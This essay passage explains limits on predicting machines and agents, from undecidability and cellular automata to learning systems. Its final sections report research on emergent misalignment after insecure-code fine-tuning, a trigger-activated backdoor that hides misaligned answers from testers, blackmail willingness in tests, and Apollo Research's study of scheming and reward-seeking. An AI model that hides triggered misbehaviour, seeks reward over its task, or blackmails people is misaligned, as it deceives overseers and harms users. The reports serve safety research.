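The steering itself remains unpredictable. Each correction is 1.8 times an error that the latest draught helped to cause, so predicting the wheels' movements an hour ahead would require predicting the draughts. Similarly, the owner of a household thermostat can predict next January's indoor temperature quite well, but not the minutes at which the heater will switch on. An observer may therefore be able to predict the results of a well-controlled system much further ahead than its actions.

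### Questions that no algorithm can answer in general

Better measurement does not help with the *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. No algorithm can do this correctly in every case. The proof goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936.

Suppose a program H solves the problem. Given the text of any program and an input for it, H always finishes and correctly outputs either "stops" or "runs forever". A programmer could then write another program, D, that takes the text of a program $p$ and uses H to find out whether $p$ stops when given its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", D enters an endless loop, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops.

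When D is given its own text as input, it runs forever if H outputs "stops" for this case, and it stops if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

*Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this result from stopping to any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. One example is whether any input image would make a robot's control program output the command "take the stairs". No algorithm can correctly decide such a property for all programs.

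The proof turns a checker for the property into a solution of the halting problem. Take any program $p$ and input $x$, and a program $q$ that does output "take the stairs" for some image. Build a new program that first runs $p$ on $x$, throws away the result, and then runs $q$ on whatever image it receives. If $p$ stops on $x$, the new program behaves like $q$ and has the property. If $p$ never stops, the new program never outputs anything and lacks the property. A checker that was always right about the stairs would therefore also reveal whether $p$ stops. (For a property that a program with no output does have, the same argument works with the opposite property.)

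Both theorems concern whole classes of programs. An engineer may still be able to prove that one robot will never take the stairs, which is easy if its program contains no such command. The theorems are also consistent with a checking tool that handles most programs and outputs "don't know" for the rest.

Proving that a class of problems is undecidable does not settle whether a particular member is. The Collatz rule halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. The Collatz conjecture is that repeating this rule eventually takes every positive whole number to 1. *Exploring Collatz Dynamics with Human-LLM Collaboration* (2026) notes that John Conway showed in 1972 that generalised versions of the rule can imitate any computer program, which makes the halting problem for the family undecidable. The original rule is only one member of that family, so Conway's result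 does not directly show that the Collatz conjecture is undecidable.

Undecidability also requires a question with no time limit. An observer who knows a program's starting state and inputs can find out whether it will output "left" within its next million steps by running it for a million steps. If the program has a fixed amount of memory and receives no new input, whether it will ever output "left" is also decidable, because it has finitely many states and must repeat itself forever once it returns to an earlier one. But one kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$, or about $10^{2466}$, possible states, so running the program until it outputs "left" or repeats a state is certain to work but may take far too long.

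The physicist Seth Lloyd applied both points to decision-makers in 2012, as Krumm and Müller (2023) recount in *Free Agency and Determinism*. Lloyd models a decision-maker as a program that outputs yes or no, or never reaches a decision. By an argument like Turing's, no algorithm can predict all such programs. If each must decide within a time $T$, an algorithm can predict them all, but any general method must sometimes take longer than $T$. Otherwise, roughly speaking, a decision-maker could run the method on itself and do the opposite before its own deadline. Lloyd's result still allows plenty of successful prediction, since a method can be fast every time for some decision-makers and some of the time for the rest.

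### Wolfram's claim about shortcuts

Some processes can be predicted much faster than they unfold. If a robot repeatedly visits five rooms in the same order, the remainder after dividing a million by five shows which room it will be in after a million visits, without tracing each one. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram calls such processes computationally reducible. He compares them to an idealised planet, whose position at any time follows from a formula.

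He argues that other processes are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that predicting their later states takes almost as much computation as the process itself. He contrasts this with chaos, where the forecaster lacks exact starting data. A forecaster of an irreducible process may have all the data and rules and still have to do that computation.

Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. He shows three side by side. Two settle into simple repetition, so their state after many steps is easy to work out. The third produces an intricate pattern with no visible regularity, and he finds it implausible that a significant shortcut exists. The pattern suggests that there is none but doesn't prove it. *Exploring Collatz Dynamics with Human-LLM Collaboration* is more cautious. After 29 approaches to the Collatz conjecture had failed, it proposes that the rule may be irreducible, but calls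 this a conjecture because a problem that is hard for known methods may not be hard for all methods.

An exact definition is also hard to find. Krumm and Müller point out that Wolfram's book does not give one. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye later proposed that a function $f$ is irreducible if every efficient program for computing $f(n)$ essentially also has to compute $f(1)$ through $f(n-1)$. It is unclear how many functions meet this definition. Modest savings do not count as a shortcut under any version of the idea, because a forecaster whose computer runs ten times faster than the process still has to do ten times as much work to forecast ten times as far.

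Irreducibility also differs from undecidability, because a system can have a shortcut even when some questions about its behaviour are undecidable. Suppose a display shows the progress of a program but advances it by one step only at seconds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The program advances only 20 steps in a million seconds, so an observer with a copy can work out what the display will show then by running those 20 steps. Yet no algorithm can determine, for every program that might be loaded, whether the display will ever show that the program has stopped. Conversely, what a program will do within a fixed number of steps is always decidable, but there may be no shortcut to the answer.

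### Predicting irreducible systems at a coarser scale

Even if a process has no shortcut, few people want to know its exact state. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld used the 256 *elementary* cellular automata to test how much easier prediction becomes when the exact state isn't needed. They reported their first results in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004).

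An elementary automaton is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value based on its own and its two neighbours' values. Three cells have eight possible combinations, and a rule assigns a 0 or 1 to each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules. Under rule 128, a cell becomes 1 only if it and both neighbours are 1. A block of 1s therefore loses one cell from each end at every step, and a block of 100 is gone after 50 steps. Under rule 146, a cell becomes 1 if the three cells are 111, 100 or 001. This small change produces patterns that look random, and Wolfram hypothesised that most rules with such complex behaviour are irreducible.

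To *coarse-grain* a rule, Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of $N$ cells and replaced each block with a single symbol. They then looked for a second rule that correctly predicts the symbols. If $A$ is the original rule, $B$ the coarse one and $P$ the replacement of blocks by symbols, the requirement is

$$P(A^N(\text{row})) = B(P(\text{row})).$$

For every possible starting row, running the original rule for $N$ steps and then simplifying must give exactly the same result as simplifying first and running the coarse rule for one step.

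Rule 146 passes this test with blocks of three, if a block counts as 1 when all three of its cells are 1 and as 0 otherwise. The coarse rule is rule 128. For example, the nine cells 111 111 110 simplify to 1, 1, 0. After three steps of rule 146, the middle block is 110, which counts as 0. Rule 128 gives the same answer in one step, since it turns 1, 1, 0 into 0. A forecaster who cares only about large solid blocks can therefore ignore the random-looking detail and use a rule that is trivial to predict.

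Some of that detail does affect the exact pattern. Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), shows that changing a few cells in the starting row of rule 146 can cause a difference that keeps spreading. But if the change leaves every block's symbol the same, the coarse pattern does not change. Israeli and Goldenfeld compare this to a chaotic system with two strange attractors, regions that its motion settles into without ever repeating exactly. A coarse description can show which attractor the system will circle even when its exact path is unpredictable.

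Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour reversals. They suspected that they had failed on these only because the search needed more computing power. For blocks of seven cells, there are $2^{128}$ ways to assign a 0 or 1 to each possible block. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, estimate that checking them by brute force at a thousandth of a second each would take about $10^{27}$ years. Their method abandons an assignment as soon as it fails, which let them search every case up to that block size on a laptop for elementary rules that simplify to other elementary rules. They found 56 new pairs but no way to coarse-grain the same 16 rules, and they left open whether it can be done.

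Coarse-graining a rule does not necessarily make it predictable, so the figure of 240 is easy to misread. Rule 105, for example, coarse-grains to rule 150, which is no simpler. A more important case is rule 110, which is *universal*, meaning that it can carry out any computation given the right starting row. It was the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be proven irreducible. They did find a predictable coarse description of it, but a trivial one that gives almost no information about what the row will look like. Under rule 110, none of the 128 possible rows of seven cells produces 01010 in its middle five cells after one step, so that pattern can appear only in the starting row. If the block 01010 counts as 1 and every other five-cell block as 0, the coarse row is all 0s from the first coarse step onward.

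Israeli and Goldenfeld found a better example in a universal automaton with 14 symbols, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. They filled in the rule table entries that the designers had left blank, so that cells kept their values in those cases. The resulting automaton had a coarse description with four symbols that never change. This description correctly represents three kinds of lasting structure and omits everything more complicated. A universal system can therefore have large-scale features that are easy to predict, even though no algorithm can answer every question about its future.

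*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) argues more broadly from such cases that irreducibility is not absolute and reflects our failure to find the right variables. The motion of the air molecules in a room is extremely complex, but the gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature in one short equation. That is a good reason to look for better variables, but the gas law does not help predict the path of one molecule. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe an automaton whose cells each contain a letter and a digit, where the letters follow rule 110 and the digits follow rule 128. Predicting the digits is easy but does not help someone who needs to know the letters.

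The same goes for agents. The robot's arrival by noon is a coarse outcome that does not depend on which way it turns. But the answer to a simple question can depend on every fine detail. Suppose an engineer makes the robot run rule 30 for a million steps, starting from a row that encodes the date, then turn left if the middle cell is 1 and right otherwise. The clerk wants to know only which way the robot will turn, but if rule 30 has no shortcut, the clerk must do about as much computation as the robot.

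### Whether autonomy implies undecidability

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, makes the much stronger claim that every truly autonomous system has some future behaviour that is undecidable, and that this is part of what makes it autonomous. Azadi defines a system as autonomous if it has internal states that its present input does not fully determine, generates actions partly from those states, and can read from and write to its environment. The delivery robot meets all three conditions, even with its learning switched off.

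The proof starts from a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. Azadi pairs each state of this machine with an internal state of the agent, has the agent's decision rule carry out the machine's steps, and uses the environment as the machine's memory tape. Predicting whether the agent will ever reach the state paired with "stop" then requires determining whether an arbitrary program stops, which no algorithm can do in every case.

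This shows that some systems that meet the definition can behave like a universal machine if set up to do so, but not that all of them do. The construction depends on choosing the agent's decision rule, whereas an actual agent already has one. It also needs enough internal states for the pairing, while the definition requires only that the agent has some. Similarly, a laptop's ability to run any program does not make its behaviour undecidable when it is running a clock.

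A thermostat is a counterexample to the theorem as worded. Suppose it starts heating when the room falls below 68°F and stops when it rises above 72°F. At 70°F, the thermostat's action depends on its internal state, "heating" or "off". It also reads and changes the room's temperature, so it meets all three conditions. If the room has 30 possible temperatures and warms and cools by fixed rules, the thermostat and room together have 60 possible states. An observer can determine whether they will ever reach a particular state by following them for 60 steps.

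Azadi's first theorem concludes that an autonomous agent must be as powerful as a universal machine, but it adds the assumption that the agent can achieve arbitrary goals. This assumption would exclude the thermostat, and probably every animal and robot. The theorem on undecidability does not state this assumption.

Even where the construction works, the undecidability comes partly from the environment. An agent with a small, fixed memory can imitate a universal machine only if it has unlimited space to write. The robot could perhaps do this by arranging marked parcels along an endless corridor, but not in an office building with room for a few thousand parcels. Azadi acknowledges that the framework often assumes unlimited resources that real systems lack.

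The proof also relies on a lemma that machines weaker than a universal one have only decidable properties. This is false for *linear bounded automata*, which are computers whose memory is limited to the length of their input. Azadi correctly notes that an observer can determine whether such a machine stops on a given input, because it has finitely many possible states. But no algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it accepts at least one input. Given any program, one can build a bounded machine that checks whether its input is a complete, correct record of that program running from start to stop. The check needs no more memory than the record occupies. The machine accepts some input exactly when the program stops, so an algorithm that could determine whether every such machine accepts anything would solve the halting problem. Undecidable questions therefore arise even for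 machines that are not universal, so they cannot serve as a mark of autonomy.

The display that advances a program only at seconds 1, 2, 4 and 8 is a counterexample to a further theorem, that undecidable behaviour must be irreducible for some starting states. The display has undecidable questions and a shortcut from every starting state. The proof mistakenly refers to starting states for which the question is undecidable. Only a class of questions can be undecidable, because the answer for any single starting state is yes or no, and one of two trivial programs outputs it correctly.

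Azadi also holds that artificial intelligence cannot have genuine autonomy, however complex it is. This is hard to reconcile with the definition, because a computer program with memory and access to external storage can meet all three conditions. *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (Clech, 2026) defines agency independently, rather than inferring it from computational difficulty, and then asks what extra assumptions would make an agent's choices hard to compute in advance. Clech does not claim to prove that human decisions meet those assumptions.

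### The agent as the source of its actions

Krumm and Müller make a more careful attempt to connect agency with computation. They start from an objection by the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, who argued that irreducibility could explain why people seem free but not whether they are free. They therefore ask what a successful prediction must contain, regardless of how long it takes.

Their example is John, a cook who could make any of thousands of breakfasts. Some mornings he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. Suppose physics is deterministic, and one evening scientists scan John and his apartment, then lock the data in a safe with a powerful computer that simulates the night and morning. The computer correctly outputs "omelette". John's thoughts that morning might seem to have had nothing to do with his choice, since the computer produced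 the same answer without him.

Krumm and Müller reply that this depends on how the computer got the answer. If it could do so by completely unrelated means, John would have reason to worry. But if every successful simulation has to include a counterpart of his memories and feelings, they are indispensable to the choice, and the safe only contained a second copy of them. Krumm and Müller call this property *computational sourcehood*. Unlike irreducibility, which is entirely about speed, it does not depend on how quickly the computer finishes.

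They conjecture that a large class of programs have this property. Textbook universal machines behave as the conjecture requires, because they run another program by imitating it one step at a time. Write $C_T(x,t)$ for the complete state of a program $T$ after $t$ steps on input $x$, and $C_U$ for the state of the universal machine $U$ that is running it. Then there is a simple read-out function $\varphi$ such that

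$$C_T(x,t) = \varphi\bigl(C_U(p_T x,\ \tau(t))\bigr),$$

where $p_T$ is the description of $T$ and $\tau(t)$ is the time at which $U$ finishes imitating step $t$. Someone who inspects the universal machine at the right moments can read off everything that $T$ is doing. The question is whether *every* universal machine must work like this.

The conjecture cannot be true for every program $T$. Some programs compute an enormous prime number and then output nothing, and a universal machine could include a list of these programs and give the empty output without computing the prime. Krumm and Müller therefore restrict the conjecture to a large class of programs that are neither trivial nor extremely wasteful.

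It is harder to say which read-out functions are acceptable. If the rule is too loose, almost anything counts as a simulation. In the 2021 version, *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, Krumm and Müller consider a machine that only counts elapsed steps. A read-out function could take the count $t$, run John's program for $t$ steps, and report the result. The counter would then qualify as a simulation of John, although the read-out function did all the simulating. They show that this trick works even for functions whose running time grows only in proportion to the amount of data they read, so limiting running time is a poor way to exclude it.

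If the rule is too strict, it excludes genuine simulations. Krumm and Müller describe a universal machine that imitates John's program step by step but encrypts every part of its working memory except the part in use. The machine contains a full copy of what John's program is doing, but no simple function can read that copy.

Krumm and Müller's final proposal is to require the read-out to preserve structure, so that states close together in John's program correspond to states close together in the simulating machine. This excludes the counter, because two nearly identical states of a program may correspond to very different counts. But they have no satisfactory general definition of "close", and they leave the conjecture unsettled.

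John could still be predictable if the conjecture were proved. A proof would mean that a general-purpose computer typically needs something like a copy of John to reproduce his choices exactly. But a friend who knows the date of his wedding anniversary might still correctly guess that he will make an omelette that morning, and anybody could predict that he will cook something. Whether others can foresee his breakfast is a separate question from whether his thoughts are its source.

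### How these limits differ from those specific to agents

Chaos, undecidability and irreducibility could still limit predictions of a robot's behaviour even if its engineers switched off its learning, published its code and goals, and kept every forecast secret, just as they do for balloons and cellular automata. In some cases, a forecaster could reduce these limits by measuring more accurately, using a faster computer, setting a deadline or asking a coarser question.

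Those remedies may achieve little once the engineers undo what they did. With its learning switched on, the robot may no longer follow the policy that last month's trips revealed. Without the published goals and code, the clerk has to infer the robot's goals from its past choices, which may fit several explanations equally well. And if the robot can read the forecasts, one extra line of code can make it turn the opposite way from the one forecast, however good the clerk's instruments and computer are.

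## Systems whose responses change with experience

Even with its learning switched off, the delivery robot can turn left at the junction on Monday and right on Tuesday, given the same order and camera image. On Tuesday it may have a key in its tray to drop off by the loading bay. Its rule is the same on both days, but what it has stored is different, and the clerk cannot see this. Once the engineers switch learning back on, both the rule and what the robot has stored depend on its history.

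### Working out a hidden state from outside

The mathematician Edward Moore analysed the clerk's position in a 1956 paper, *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*. He imagined an experimenter with a sealed box that has a finite number of inner states. The experimenter can give the box inputs and watch its outputs, but cannot open it. Suppose the box has two buttons, a lamp and four states:

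| Inner state | Lamp | State after button 0 | State after button 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | D | C |
| B | off | A | C |
| C | off | D | D |
| D | on | B | B |

The experimenter knows this table and finds the lamp off, so the box is in A, B or C. Pressing 0 sends both A and C to D, and after that no experiment can reveal which of the two it was. Pressing 1 sends both A and B to C. Any two of the states respond differently to one of the buttons, but with only one box the experimenter can't be sure of finding out where it started, because the first press may send two possible starting states to the same state.

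To predict the lamp's responses, an experimenter needs to know the box's current state, which one press of 0 reveals. The box is in D if the lamp comes on and in A if it stays off. From then on the experimenter can predict the lamp's response to any series of presses. Moore proved that a similar test works for every box with $n$ distinguishable states and takes at most $n(n-1)/2$ presses.

Moore showed that an experimenter without the table cannot identify a box with certainty from any finite set of experiments, because some different box would have given all the same results. A limit on the number of states can make identification possible, but it may take very long. Suppose a box has ten digit keys and a lamp that lights only after one six-digit code, and it resets after every six digits. Such a box needs no more than twelve inner states. Someone who opened the casing could read the code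 at once, but an experimenter limited to pressing keys may have to try all million codes, which would take 116 days at ten seconds each. Each extra digit would add only two states but multiply the number of trials by ten.

How badly this affects a forecast depends on what is being forecast. Suppose an experimenter thinks the box is equally likely to have a code that lights the lamp or to be a dummy whose lamp never lights. After 900,000 failures, the experimenter can be almost certain that the next trial will also fail. But there is still a 9 per cent chance that one of the remaining codes works, and that chance would matter a great deal if the box controlled a detonator instead of a lamp.

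The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster distinguished trivial from non-trivial machines. A *trivial machine* always gives the same output for the same input. A *non-trivial machine* has an inner state that affects its output and that its own operation changes. With four inputs and four outputs, there are $4^4 = 256$ trivial machines. If the machine also has four inner states, there are $16^{16}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, ways to specify its outputs and state changes, though some of them behave alike. A bedside lamp that goes on and off with the same button is non-trivial but easy to predict, so von Foerster's conclusion that non-trivial machines are unpredictable for an outsider is too strong. An outsider has trouble when there are many possible machines and only rare inputs would distinguish them.

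### The same situation, a different action

An observer who overlooks part of a system's state will sometimes see the system act differently in what looks like the same situation. Frosini (2008), in *Does intelligence imply contradiction?*, tries to turn this into a theorem. Suppose an observer distinguishes four conditions of a robot and five of its surroundings, which makes 20 combinations. Frosini calls the robot *contradictory* for this observer if the same combination occurs twice and the robot's next condition is different each time.

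If the surroundings look deterministic to the clerk, so that each combination always leads to the same next condition of the surroundings, then the robot must be contradictory if it lasts more than 20 steps but eventually goes out of service. There are only 20 combinations, so one has to occur twice. If the robot did the same thing both times, the clerk would see the same sequence of events repeat forever, and the robot would never go out of service.

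Frosini measures intelligence by how long something survives, and so summarises the result as "Any sufficiently intelligent entity must be contradictory." The proof supports a much weaker claim, because it guarantees only one exception to consistent behaviour, which can be the breakdown itself. A light bulb that looks the same every evening for a month and then burns out is contradictory by this definition, even though a forecast that it would light was wrong only on the last evening.

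Frosini's informal explanation, which is more useful than the theorem, is that somebody who changes their mind seems inconsistent to people who cannot follow the reasons. Ludwig Wittgenstein rejected much of his early philosophy, and a casual reader may see only a contradiction where a scholar can trace the steps. Similarly, the robot seems inconsistent to the clerk who sees it turn left before the fire drill and right after it, but not to an engineer who can see the travel-time estimates.

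### Predicting what the learner will experience

The engineer's advantage does not last, however. If the robot's corridor estimate is $e_0$ today and its next $n$ trips through the corridor take $m_1, \ldots, m_n$ minutes, the update rule gives

$$e_n = \left(\tfrac{4}{5}\right)^n e_0 + \tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(\tfrac{4}{5}\right)^{n-k} m_k.$$

After twenty more corridor trips, today's estimate will contribute only about 1 per cent of the new one, and the rest will come from trips that have not happened yet. Even an engineer who knows the starting state and the update rule perfectly must still predict the traffic to predict the new estimate.

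In *The Problem of Prediction in Artificial Intelligence and Synthetic Biology*, Bianchini goes further and calls an autonomous system's behaviour unpredictable because the system learns from its data and surroundings, and because indefinitely many variables in those surroundings can affect it. But a rough forecast of the surroundings may be enough to predict its behaviour. The robot's new estimate is a weighted average of the old one and the recorded times, so if the old estimate is 4 minutes and every corridor trip takes between 4 and 5, the estimate will stay between 4 and 5 whatever the order of the trips. If the loading bay always takes 6 minutes, the engineer can also predict that the robot will keep preferring the corridor.

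The robot's choices affect what it experiences, so one accident can affect its behaviour for a long time. After the fire drill, its estimates were 5.4 minutes for the corridor and 5 for the loading bay. Suppose the corridor goes back to taking 4 minutes. The robot needs two more trips through it to bring the estimate below 5, first to 5.12 and then to 4.90. But it now uses the corridor only on its exploratory trips, one in ten, so recovering from a single drill takes twenty trips on average. The robot does recover because it never stops exploring, but some learners do stop and may never recover.

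### When early choices reinforce themselves

The *Pólya urn*, named after the mathematician George Pólya, is about the simplest system whose responses change with experience. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. If drawing red means turning left and drawing blue means turning right, each choice makes the same choice more likely next time, regardless of how well it turned out.

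The order of the colours does not affect a sequence's probability. Red, red, blue has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and blue, red, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. In general, a particular sequence with $r$ reds and $b$ blues in $n$ draws has probability $r!\,b!/(n+1)!$. There are $n!/(r!\,b!)$ such sequences, so

$$P(r \text{ reds in } n \text{ draws}) = \frac{n!}{r!\,b!}\cdot\frac{r!\,b!}{(n+1)!} = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

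In $n$ draws, every number of reds from 0 to $n$ is equally likely. As the draws continue, the share of red settles to a fixed value, which at the outset is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Examining the urn more closely would not help predict this value, because two urns that start with identical contents can end up 10 per cent red and 90 per cent red.

The long-run share of red is much easier to predict after some draws have been observed. Suppose eight of the first ten draws are red. The urn then contains nine red balls and three blue, and the long-run share of red follows a Beta(9, 3) distribution, whose density is proportional to $x^8(1-x)^2$. Its mean is 9/12 = 0.75, and there is a 97 per cent chance that red will be in the majority in the long run. The standard deviation has fallen from 0.29 before the first draw to 0.12, and after 80 reds in 100 draws it would be 0.04.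 By then the proportion of red in the urn is nearly fixed, although each draw remains uncertain.

Someone who sees only the colours cannot tell that earlier draws from the urn affect later ones. The draws have exactly the same probabilities as tosses of a coin with a fixed bias that was chosen at random beforehand. Both assumptions give equally good forecasts, but they differ on what would have happened if the first few draws had gone the other way.

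*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a real learner that behaves somewhat like this. Zhong trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, by reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn a high reward more likely. The model set the rewards itself by rating each of its answers from 0 to 9 without any criteria. Zhong ran the training 60 times, 30 for each of two ways of asking for the rating. Every run started from the same model and used the same 2,400 prompts in the same order.

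The runs produced very different models. One professed love for the universe, another became a Party loyalist, and others produced strings of hyphenated words or praised their own answers as worth full marks. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen, made by Alibaba. Afterwards, some versions claimed to be other models, and one claimed to be the Guardian Angel of China. The experiment shows that knowing a learner's starting point and its list of lessons may not be enough to predict its behaviour, because chance differences in its early answers can change what it learns from later ones. Zhong calls this a toy project and did not test most of the design choices, so it does not show how often ordinary training diverges like this.

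### A learner whose average result can be foreseen

A learner that responds to its mistakes can be far more predictable. Suppose cameras show the robot, after each trip, whether each of the two routes would have made it late. The robot starts with a weight of 1 on each route and picks a route for each trip with probability proportional to its weight. Whenever a route would have made it late, the robot multiplies that route's weight by $e^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number. This is a version of the Hedge algorithm.

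Over $T$ trips, let $L$ be the expected number of times the robot is late, and $L^*$ the number of times it would have been late by always using whichever route turned out better. The difference is the robot's expected *regret*. The two weights add up to 2 at the start. At the end they add up to at least $e^{-\eta L^*}$, the weight of the better route alone. On a trip where the robot has probability $p_t$ of being late, the total shrinks by a factor of at most $e^{-\eta p_t + \eta^2/8}$, by a standard inequality. Multiplying these factors gives

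$$e^{-\eta L^*} \le 2\,e^{-\eta L + \eta^2 T/8}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L - L^* \le \frac{\ln 2}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

For 1,000 trips, the best choice of $\eta$ is about 0.074, and the bound is 18.6. We can predict that the robot will have, on average, at most about 19 more late arrivals than if it had known from the start which route would turn out better. For 100,000 trips, with a smaller $\eta$, the bound is 186, which is fewer than two extra late arrivals per thousand trips.

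This bound holds for any pattern of traffic, even one designed by somebody who knows the algorithm and wants to cause as much trouble as possible. The clerk therefore does not need to forecast the traffic to obtain it, but cannot use it to predict which way the robot will turn on the 400th trip. The bound also does not guarantee that the parcels will arrive on time, because if both routes are always blocked, the robot has no regret and is always late. To forecast punctuality, the clerk also needs to know something about the routes. If one of them would cause at most 50 late arrivals in 1,000 trips, the robot's expected number of late arrivals is at most 69.

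### Predicting knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that learning limits how well we can predict whole societies. He held that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that no scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow. He concluded that no scientific method can predict the course of history.

Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with a Stone Age conversation in which somebody predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. The speaker has to explain what a wheel is and, by describing the rim, spokes and hub, invents it, so nobody else will invent it in the next ten years.

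The argument shows that nobody can state a discovery in full before someone has made it. This is close to true by definition, and many other forecasts remain possible. A predictor can know what the learner will find out. A teacher knows what the pupils will have learned about fractions by Friday, and an engineer who has timed the routes knows which one a robot will come to prefer. A predictor can also predict that people will learn something without knowing what it is. The day before an election, anyone can predict that the country will soon know who won, and a Stone Age forecaster could have predicted that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy stones.

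Popper's second premise therefore needs to be narrower. When a discovery's effect on history depends on its exact content, nobody can foresee that effect in detail without already knowing the content. But some discoveries change what people do in much the same way whatever their details. Popper's more formal argument concerned self-prediction, in which a predictor tries to calculate its own future results.

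An observer cannot rely on one simple learning program to work out every system's pattern from its past behaviour. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, showed in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no simple program can do this for all complex patterns. He considered endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a computer program can generate. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, it guesses every next digit correctly.

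For any predictor that is itself a computer program, another program can generate a sequence whose every digit the predictor gets wrong. This second program repeatedly runs the predictor on the digits so far and adds the opposite of its guess. It is only slightly longer than the predictor, because it consists of the predictor plus a fixed instruction to reverse its guesses. If the extra instruction has length $c$, a predictor that can learn every sequence with a program of length up to $n$ must itself be longer than $n - c$. Therefore, no computable predictor can learn every sequence that a program can generate.

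Legg also proved that such powerful predictors exist for every $n$, but that beyond some level of complexity, mathematicians working from a fixed, consistent set of axioms cannot prove that any particular predictor is one of them. Like Turing's theorem, both results concern a whole class of cases. A predictor for a single robot can contain a model of that robot, and if the robot settles into a simple routine, predicting that it will do the same as yesterday may be good enough.

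### Predicting what training will produce

Developers of language models have to predict a learner on a large scale. They choose the starting model, the update rule and most of its experience, so they should be able to predict its behaviour much better than the clerk could, but it can still surprise them.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model also gave harmful answers in conversations unrelated to code, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans or offering dangerous advice. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions and about 6 per cent of the time on a broader set chosen in advance. Insecure code did not have this effect when the users in the training examples asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security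 class.

The researchers had not predicted this and found it by accident. Before publishing, they asked other researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be, mixing the real results with plausible invented ones. Owain Evans, who led the work, reported that the respondents found the real results highly surprising. The survey was informal, but including invented results was a sensible precaution because people who know a result tend to think they would have expected it.

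Another version of the experiment resembles the combination lock. The researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The model then gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present. A tester who did not know the trigger could easily have concluded that the model was safe.

Now that researchers know about the effect, they can look for others like it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tried the reverse. They used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations, and found that good behaviour can also spread well beyond the training examples. Researchers can therefore expect narrow training to have broad effects, but they are less able to say which examples will cause which effects.

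In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda's team at Google DeepMind (2026) studied unwanted traits that models pick up from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Two of the traits were confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in a contrived test. Removing the examples that display a trait often works badly. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the example answers removed both of these traits, while dropping the same prompts did not. Engels and Nanda still do not know which examples, or which features of them, cause the traits to persist after filtering.

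Other results of training are more regular. Yuchen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, examined how reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Across 13 models and 10 training algorithms, a single direction of change accounted for over 99 per cent of the improvement in reasoning, and the model moved along it at a nearly steady rate. Yuchen and colleagues could therefore extrapolate from a short early stretch of training to its end, which made training up to 2.5 times faster while keeping more than 96 per cent of the reasoning performance. However, this method forecasts a skill that developers are already measuring, in a run that has already started. Betley and colleagues could not have used it to learn that they should test their coding model's views on enslaving humans.

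Apollo Research studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* explains that testing finished models is now the company's second priority because such tests cannot show what the next generation of models will do. The company now mainly studies how training produces behaviour. In December, it published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework describing the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning.

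A simplified calculation shows how such a pressure can work. Suppose a share $p$ of a model's attempts at a task show some trait, and these attempts earn $g$ more reward on average than the others. In a basic model of reinforcement learning, the log-odds of the trait, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, rise at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)g$. For a trait that appears in one attempt in a thousand, they therefore rise about 250 times more slowly at first than for one that appears in half of them. If the model meanwhile learns another way to earn the same reward, $g$ falls to zero and the trait stops spreading. The research group Geodesic has used a toy model to explore such "rich-get-richer" dynamics and how much they depend on the state of the model before reinforcement learning begins.

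If developers spread a fixed number of attempts over many kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets less practice, while a strategy that works on all of them can benefit from every attempt. Apollo Research and its co-authors therefore predict that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One of these is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and aims for that.

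Researchers can check this forecast about the direction of change before a large training run by measuring the relevant quantities in smaller runs. But they have to decide which traits to measure, and before 2025 few people training a model to write code would have thought to measure how often it recommended enslaving humanity.

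## Predicting an agent from its goals and past choices

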